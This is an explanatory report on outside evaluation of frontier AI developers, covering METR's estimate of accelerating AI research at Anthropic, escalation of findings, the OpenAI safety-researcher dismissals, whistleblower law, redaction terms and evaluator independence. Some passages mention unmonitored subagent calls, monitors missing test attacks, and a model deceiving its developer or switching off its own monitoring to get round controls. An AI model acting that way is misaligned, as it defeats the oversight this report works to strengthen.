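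METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2. METR called its estimate substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. The 80 per cent figure is therefore much weaker evidence than the benchmark trend.

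AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now used AI to try many more ideas. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

METR found no convincing evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident about this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

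The overall estimate could also be wrong in either direction. AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. But METR could be underestimating the pace if automation of further research tasks is already speeding up progress.

### Twelvefold productivity

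Staff gave a much higher estimate in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions. On average, they estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is different from the pace of a whole company.

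A twelvefold gain for individuals might be compatible with a doubling for the company. Suppose, for example, that half the time on a research project goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs, which AI doesn't shorten. The project then takes 0.5 ÷ 12 + 0.5, or about 54 per cent, of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI reduced the first half to nothing, the project would be only twice as fast. Anthropic's split is unknown, and some of the extra experiments that AI makes possible will produce nothing useful.

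People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current models. Still, the developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to distrust similar estimates now.

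The wording of a survey question also matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain would mean. One straightforward reading is that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all their AI tools but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. Someone who votes for "4x" in a poll may mean only that a coding task that used to take a day now takes a morning or less.

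In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. A better survey would ask about particular tasks that staff had recently finished and compare the answers with logs. It could also ask what they had stopped doing, since people easily forget the extra time they spend checking an agent's work. Even then, surveys would be useful mainly for noticing changes and finding people to interview. A decision-maker should hear about the doubling since the summer as a reason to look further, without treating 12 as an alternative to METR's estimate of 2.

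### Anthropic's response and outside criticism

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company on the day of publication. As its Responsible Scaling Officer, he was one of the two people who decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including its position under its scaling policy.

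His broad agreement makes it less likely that METR badly misread the data, since he knew what METR had seen. But it doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because he and METR relied on much of the same evidence.

Brinsa criticises Anthropic's earlier statement, in its public August risk report, that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

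This criticism is fair, because the central estimate is so close to 2, and the uncertainty so wide, that it hardly matters which side of 2 the estimate is on. The accurate message would have been that Anthropic might well have passed a doubling already. METR concluded in a separate review that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. After reading the acceleration report, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have "already been crossed".

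Other critics objected more to Anthropic's conduct than to METR's method. The Indian Express reports that some safety researchers and commentators called the company's approach contradictory because it urged the industry to slow down while its own development was speeding up. This is a serious complaint about policy, but it doesn't affect the estimate.

Zvi accepted the estimate and thought it should not have surprised anyone. He noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Results that change people's minds deserve a little extra weight, because those people were less likely to be looking for that result. It would help if evaluators routinely wrote down their expectations before seeing the data.

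Zvi also wrote that, by a naive extrapolation, AI systems that fully automate their own improvement could be less than a year away. The published evidence is a weak basis for this forecast because it covers about a year of faster progress on tasks that are easy to grade. METR was unsure how that progress carries over to open-ended work and whether it had missed a bottleneck.

### Writing the briefing

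A briefing on this evidence for an executive deciding whether to tighten security might read:

> Our models are probably improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 on tasks we can specify and grade. The figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and our team does not fully agree on it. Part of the apparent speed-up may come from an unusually slow earlier period or from how we calculate the index. We will be more confident if the next two internal models keep to the new trend, and we will withdraw the claim if they return to the old one. The pace may already have doubled, which is when you said you would tighten security.

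The executive gets the finding and its uncertainty in the same sentence, which makes it harder for someone to copy the number into a slide without the uncertainty. In 2025 Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, complained about an earlier METR project that measured the length of tasks models could complete. He thought the technical report was mostly written responsibly, but that METR's blog and tweets had dropped its careful qualifications (*The latest AI scaling graph*). A busy executive is even less likely than a journalist to go back to the full report.

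The confidence expressed in a briefing should reflect everything the evaluators are unsure about. For METR's estimate, that means giving the range 1.3 to 3 instead of the narrower statistical interval. If team members disagree, they should tell the executive and preferably include the dissenters' own number.

Other interpretations of a result are worth including only if they could affect the decision. The possibility that the models had a slow period before October 2025 belongs in the briefing because it would mean they had only returned to a normal pace. Errors in a few benchmark questions can go in an appendix unless correcting them would move the result across the threshold.

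The evaluators should also commit in advance to what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise a team that believes progress is accelerating can explain away a disappointing model as a temporary setback, and a sceptical executive can always ask for one more data point. The evidence has to be something they will observe before the decision becomes irreversible, because results that arrive in two years can't help someone who has to decide this week.

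The hardest part is explaining how the finding affects the decision without making the decision for the decision-maker. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 40 per cent chance that the model has crossed a danger threshold. Extra security would cost $5 million in delay, and if the model has crossed, the expected loss without that security is $20 million. The expected loss from doing nothing is therefore 0.40 × $20 million, or $8 million, so the extra security is worth buying even though the model probably hasn't crossed. The break-even probability is 5 ÷ 20, or 25 per cent.

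The evaluators are responsible for the 40 per cent figure, and the executive for the two costs, which depend on what the company values and can afford. The $20 million is probably the most speculative number in the calculation, and for a catastrophic risk it may be impossible to estimate reliably. But even a rough calculation prevents the common error of arguing about whether the model is "above" or "below" the threshold when a probability much lower than a half would justify action.

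## Escalating findings and making them public

An executive can read a clear briefing, agree with it and still do nothing until after the release. Embedded staff then need someone else to report their findings to. Outside evaluators also need to know what they can publish, and what could happen to them, or to an employee who helped them, if they publish something the company would have preferred to keep private.

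### When the developer doesn't act

In March 2026, METR found a bug at Anthropic that left subagent calls unmonitored (a subagent is a helper that an AI agent starts to do part of its task). Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, METR's public report doesn't describe any formal process that would have applied if Anthropic had refused. The two organisations may have agreed on one privately. If they hadn't, METR was relying on goodwill, which is easier for a company to show when a fix is quick than when a finding would delay a model by two months.

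An escalation ladder sets out in advance who hears about a finding next if the first person doesn't deal with it. Charnock and colleagues propose one that runs from a senior safety employee to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. Most findings should go first to the team that runs the faulty system.

An evaluator should report every confirmed fault the same day to the team responsible for the system, unless the finding is that the team has been hiding something. That team can usually repair the fault fastest, and it can tell her if she has misunderstood what she saw. But if she reports only to that team, it is judging its own work. It may dispute the severity, or accept the finding and give it low priority. A fault that two engineers settle informally may also leave no record, so another team with the same bug never hears about it.

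A senior safety officer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, can give orders to several teams and answers for the result. The evaluator should go to the officer when the team misses an agreed repair date, disputes a serious finding, or doesn't control all the systems involved. Charnock and colleagues warn that the officer may have reasons to play down a difficult finding, or may lack the authority to impose an expensive remedy. Requiring the officer to reply in writing, with reasons, within a fixed number of days would help with the first problem because the board could later read the reply.

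The board, or an independent committee, can overrule management. It should be told of a serious finding if the officer rejects it or misses the deadline, and immediately if the finding concerns the officer or the chief executive. This only works if the directors are independent, have the power to act, and can understand the findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest using OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, although the Trust has no veto over an ordinary release. Transluce's engagement at OpenAI has the clearest route to a board committee in the published terms of current engagements, but that route covers disputes about access, not findings the company has ignored.

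Escalation can also last as long as an evaluator's visit. If the team, the officer and the board each have five working days to respond, the process can take three weeks, which is as long as METR's stay at Anthropic in March. An evaluator whose visit has ended may not learn until the next one whether anybody fixed the fault. The agreement should therefore let her come back to check, or require the officer to report each repair to her.

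Charnock and colleagues do not specify exactly what should trigger escalation. One workable rule would depend on what a fault makes possible. For example, any fault that lets an agent reach model weights or switch off its own monitoring could go to the board if it is still unresolved after ten working days. Directors would see a handful of such faults a year, and nobody would have to argue about whether a fault was "serious".

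A government body can investigate and may be able to compel a remedy when everyone inside the company has declined to act. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator send this body a tailored, largely unredacted report, but only in cases such as potential violations of the law or imminent threats to safety. The agreement would name the body, the threshold for reporting and any information the evaluator must still leave out. An evaluator who thinks people are in immediate danger shouldn't have to wait three weeks for the earlier steps to fail.

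Charnock and colleagues expect that reporting to the government will be hard to establish while the arrangements are voluntary, because companies may refuse to host evaluators who can report them. Evaluators also need to know whom to contact. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. METR's subagent bug would probably not qualify, because no model was known to have exploited it.

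Evaluators already talk to politicians. METR (2026) lists written testimony on the Hugging Face break-in that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate on 30 September, a month after METR published its report. A Senate hearing can put public pressure on a company, but it is a slow way to get a monitor fixed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to explain things to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

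OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that an investigation had found the three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, they alleged a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

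Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

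Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

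These accounts overlap. If a researcher gave METR a document that OpenAI considered off limits, the company would see a breach of information policy where the researcher saw ordinary cooperation. OpenAI dismissed the three, all of whom worked on safety, and publicly gave information handling as the reason. Outsiders don't know what information was involved, who received it, whether anyone had approved its release, or whether the researchers' criticism influenced the decision. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal but leaves the public unable to check either account.

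The dismissals have the same effect on other staff whichever version is right. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand testimony from someone with a grievance. Still, an employee who knows that two colleagues link their dismissal to METR, and doesn't know which rule they broke, has a strong reason to tell METR as little as possible.

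Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR turned out to be at least partly wrong. In November, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, although its scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

A developer could prevent much of this trouble by giving each employee who deals with evaluators a short document that lists what the employee can share without asking and names the person who decides about everything else. The employee would also keep a log of what they shared, which both sides could check if the company later accused the employee of sharing too much.

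### Whistleblower protection

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

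The protection covers only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

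METR is not on SB 53's list of protected recipients, so an employee who tells METR about an unmonitored agent seems to get no protection from the law for that conversation, even if briefing METR is part of his job. He could safely send the same facts to the attorney general if they met the threshold. Korbak's internal warnings might count as protected reports if he was covered by Californian law and had told the right people about a specific danger. A warning that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor might be too general.

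SB 53 also does little for outside evaluators. Earlier drafts covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final text refers to employees, and METR's staff working at Anthropic are employed by METR. California's general whistleblower law should protect them from retaliation by METR if they report a suspected violation of the law to the state. But it gives them no obvious claim against Anthropic, which could retaliate by no longer inviting METR. Remedies such as reinstatement and back pay are poorly suited to that situation.

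Federal protection is piecemeal. The most useful part for outsiders is probably the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which protects individuals from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exemption covers contractors as well as employees. It is less certain to protect them against a claim that they broke a non-disclosure agreement.

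SB 53 makes this exemption more valuable. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An evaluator who finds that a company is ignoring its framework therefore has a suspected violation to report, but one who finds a dangerous practice that the framework allows may have no violation to report.

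Securities law could become relevant too. Anthropic was planning to go public in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and listed companies can't punish employees for reporting suspected shareholder fraud. That protection might cover an employee who knew the company had misled investors about a safety failure, but it wouldn't cover concern about a weak monitor on its own. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI dangers, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

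Contracts can close some of these gaps. Charnock and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Software companies make similar promises to people who report security flaws. Charnock and colleagues also want confidentiality clauses to allow whistleblowing, and evaluators to be protected from their own employers as well as the developer. METR, for example, might be tempted to discourage an employee from going to the attorney general, because that would put its access to Anthropic at risk. Charnock and colleagues admit that it would be hard to define what an evaluator can report.

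The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter also asks for protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, according to Reuters. A useful clause would bar the developer from ending an evaluator's access because she reported to a public authority, and would require written reasons if it ends her access for any other cause within a year of the report.

### Negotiating the right to publish

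A finding that the company has ignored can still have an effect if the public hears about it. Editorial control and redaction rights can both prevent that. Editorial control is the power to decide what a report concludes and whether it is published. A redaction right is supposed to be narrower, letting the developer remove only specified kinds of information.

Suppose an evaluator writes that a monitor missed 12 of 20 test attacks, all of them through one internal tool. If the company removes the tool's name, the method is harder for attackers to copy, and readers still learn that the monitor is weak. If the company removes "12 of 20", it hides the finding. A contract that lets the company remove anything "confidential" permits both changes, because neither the name nor the number was public.

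In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies were worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff observe embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

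Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

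Reuters' account and the companies' replies are easier to reconcile than they seem. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind already in use, that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If nearly everything the evaluator sees is confidential, the company can decide which evidence the evaluator may publish without having a right to approve the full text.

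METR's proposal of 14 October asked for private interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. The next day Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It kept a right to make narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what was removed. This meets METR's request on redactions. Anthropic's encouragement to staff to talk openly partly meets the request on interviews, but doesn't explicitly guarantee privacy.

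A deadline for the company's review matters as much as the wording of its right to redact, because a report on how a model is monitored is of little use once the model has been replaced. So far, reports have come out quickly. METR and Redwood Research published their Hugging Face report ten days after their last visit to OpenAI, and METR published its report on AI research at Anthropic a week after the work ended.

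Several sets of terms are now public. Charnock and colleagues describe the terms for the Hugging Face report, and Zvi quotes Apollo Research's terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* gives more detail on METR's embedded team. METR's summary gives the terms for its November report on research at Anthropic, and uncutnews.ch republished that summary in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

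| Engagement | What the developer can redact | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face break-in | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of scope and terms | How significant the redactions are |
| METR's November report on research at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it to a significant degree |
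| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | What kind of information is missing, and whether METR thinks the redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

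METR's new terms at Anthropic look the strongest, but a lot depends on whether the three named categories are the only information that can be redacted. Amodei's September proposal also allowed redaction of commercially sensitive information, which could include almost anything about how an AI company trains a model. According to Zvi, Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about.

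Charnock and colleagues discuss a blunter option, an exit clause that lets the developer block a report but not conceal the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. It would also let readers draw conclusions from a blocked report. Suppose half of all reports are unfavourable, and companies block 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the favourable ones. Then about 86 per cent of blocked reports are unfavourable (0.30 ÷ 0.35). Readers could reasonably assume that a blocked report was unfavourable, but they wouldn't know whether the problem was a badly configured monitor or a deceptive model.

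Redaction notices also don't cover what evaluators themselves chose to leave out. METR and Redwood said that they had edited the Hugging Face report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They added that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. They deserve credit for admitting this, but the report is still probably a little gentler than one by investigators who never expected to need OpenAI's cooperation again.

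### When the evidence is a conversation

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo needs either the company's attestation or independent proof before it can publish what staff have told it.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weekends in September. Apollo could check the monitor's logs for a gap and publish any it finds. If it can't access the logs, it can ask OpenAI to attest on the record that the monitor was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. Readers would then learn that something about the monitoring remains unconfirmed.

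A rule of this kind makes sense because engineers misremember things, and an offhand remark shouldn't appear in a public report as the company's position. But the request for an attestation reveals to OpenAI what somebody said, and if only three engineers work on the monitor, OpenAI can quickly work out who said it. After the October dismissals, an engineer might understandably decide not to mention the two weekends. Apollo can reduce this risk by searching the logs before it asks for anything, and by asking about the monitor's whole history instead of two particular weekends.

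### The redactions in METR's November report

The hardest test of these terms so far came on 5 November, when METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR published its overall conclusions about risk, as the terms allowed. But according to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR responded by describing what was missing as precisely as it could. The report includes a table of important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. According to METR's summary, the table and other explanations in the text account for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information that Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

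Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who replied for the company, gave two reasons in a post that ETV Bharat prints in full. He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", worsening the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that the company was still weighing.

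The roadmap argument is serious. If the report had identified a technique that halved the time needed for experiments, every competitor would have tried it within weeks. But this is a stronger reason to hide techniques than to hide results, and according to Scripps News, the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was dangerous and how much was merely valuable to a company about to sell shares, because both kinds would be blacked out in the same way.

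Readers can examine the published benchmark trend and argue about METR's choices, but they can't do the same for its finding that no bottleneck was likely to stop progress in the next year. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR itself was not confident in that finding, so criticism from outside experts would have been more useful there than anywhere else in the report.

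METR made a similar point about the evidence as a whole. Much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. The warning is fair, because some of METR's own team disagreed with the main estimate after seeing all the evidence, and a trusted summary is a reasonable substitute for evidence that any competent person would read the same way.

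METR's May report on risks from internal agents shows that evaluators can sometimes disclose more. It drew on non-public information from four developers, and METR stated that the report noted every redaction important to its conclusions. However, its subject was easier to discuss publicly. A company can disclose how often its monitors miss something without telling rivals how to train a better model, but explaining why its research is speeding up comes close to listing its best ideas.

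Anthropic could still make the November evidence more useful without publishing it now. It could release the redacted passages after a year, when most of the techniques will be out of date. It could let a second independent team read the full report and publish whether they agree with METR. This would reveal few secrets and test the judgement that readers currently have to trust. Or it could give an unredacted copy to a government body with the expertise to question it.

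The November report came from a separate, earlier project, so it doesn't test the terms Anthropic announced in October. The first report from METR's embedded team will be a better test. If Anthropic again removes most of the best evidence, METR will have the right to tell readers that it thinks the removal was wrong. The terms for the November report don't seem to have included that right.

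## Keeping embedded staff independent

A right to publish unwelcome findings does little if evaluators are reluctant to write them. An evaluator may want another contract from the company, or a job there. She may need its permission to return next year. She may also like the people whose work she is judging, or have gradually come to think about risk as they do. These pressures need different remedies, and every remedy has drawbacks.

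| Pressure | How it can soften a report | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The next fee depends on a satisfied client | Money from donors, a shared fund or the state | It takes longer to arrange, and the new funder may have interests of its own |
| Future work or a job | She avoids offending a possible employer | A cooling-off period before she can join the company | Fewer people want the post |
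| Access | The company can decline to invite her back | A fixed term that the company can end early only for a security breach | The company may be stuck with a poor evaluator |
| Friendship | She gives people she likes the benefit of the doubt | Rotation | Each newcomer has to learn the systems |
| The host's view of risk | She stops noticing what everybody there accepts | Review by colleagues who are not embedded | More outsiders see the company's secrets |

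In-house safety staff will always face financial pressure, because the company pays their salaries and often gives them shares. If a tester holds shares worth $500,000 and a delayed release would lower the share price by 2 per cent, an objection that delays the release costs her $10,000. A separate reporting line stops the product team from punishing her but doesn't change that loss. Her employer can at least avoid tying her bonus to release dates.

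Adopting the host's view of risk is the hardest problem to detect, because the evaluator doesn't feel any pressure. If everyone on a monitoring team regards a two-day backlog of flags as normal, an evaluator who found it alarming in her first week may not mention it in her sixth month. Adopting the host's view can also affect which questions she asks. If she and the company's safety staff both worry mainly about models escaping human control, they may sincerely agree but neglect what agents do with customers' data.

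Evaluators can also disclose their conflicts of interest, which takes little effort. Charnock and colleagues think disclosure is particularly important in a field with so few experts. But it doesn't remove the conflict, and it can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

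### The Evaluator Forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of 12 research organisations. Its September letter asked developers to accept five conditions:

- Developers don't own or govern their embedded evaluators, do no other significant business with them, and never make a payment or reward depend on the findings.
- They embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
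- Evaluators are open about their methods, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, subject only to narrow, time-limited redactions.
- Developers don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

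These conditions deal well with pay and access. They don't mention rotation or cooling-off periods, and they cover friendship and future jobs only through a general duty to "disclose and mitigate" conflicts of interest.

The companies have replied mainly through their own policies. In September, OpenAI said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, disclose conflicts, and let assessors control their findings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. In October, Anthropic set out requirements for evaluators, including that they have no stake in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also thinks that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Both companies still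 choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern.

The Forum has interests of its own, since its members are among the organisations that developers would hire or host. Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether staff on an evaluation simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

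Bak-Coleman's most awkward example comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman took this from the report's own disclosures, so METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks. But readers still need to know how much an evaluator who might soon work for Anthropic influenced the conclusions.

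American heart associations let an expert with a relevant commercial tie discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects, a sensible rule that Bak-Coleman also cites. An evaluator in job talks could similarly explain technical evidence to her colleagues and leave the judgement about risk to them. Losing one vote would hurt the team much less than losing a specialist.

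### The ties of current evaluators

**Faculty** has the clearest conflict of interest. Its owner, Accenture, has two reasons to keep Anthropic happy: the fee for the evaluations and the companies' joint business group, which may be worth more. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

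Anthropic defended paying for the work directly by saying that it is important and urgent, and that there is no settled way to fund it. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing one client, while a small nonprofit that depends on fees might not be. The partnership isn't exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but each could bring the same conflict of interest. Anthropic could reduce the problem by committing several years of funding in advance and barring anyone who sells the joint group's services from managing the evaluators. Even then, Faculty's reports would deserve more checking than those of an evaluator with no business at stake.

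METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. That should make it easier to refuse a developer's money. METR accepts free model access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research. It could probably buy tokens if a developer stopped providing them free, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model or a place for its staff in the developer's offices.

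Critics also object to METR's donors and social circle. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader case against the Forum's members. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. He also quotes METR's own test for conflicts, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

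These ties are a good reason for evaluators to publish their donors' stakes in AI companies. They are not evidence that any donor has changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman says his point is about the structure more than individuals' intentions. In its November report, METR told the public, shortly before a planned share sale, that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed, which is some evidence against a crude version of the charge. The more plausible danger is that people who share friends, donors and ideas with the company overlook the same risks it does. Embedding organisations from outside that circle would help more than further disclosure.

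Goodfire's work at OpenAI, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will use its own software platform there, so a successful engagement also advertises the product. Anthropic took part in the $50 million funding round that Goodfire announced in April 2025, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). If Anthropic still has its stake, it partly owns a company that is examining the training runs of its main rival.

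That tie could make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, or just make OpenAI more reluctant to share secrets. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It seems best to treat Goodfire as a skilled supplier whose published results can be useful but aren't an independent assessment of OpenAI.

### What happened when polluters stopped paying their auditors

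The best evidence on pay comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories must commission a yearly environmental audit. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system.

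Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the worst polluters.

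The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but it tested the changes together, so it doesn't show that outside money would have worked without the random assignment or the repeat measurements. METR has outside money, but Anthropic chose METR, and no second team is known to be repeating a sample of its tests.

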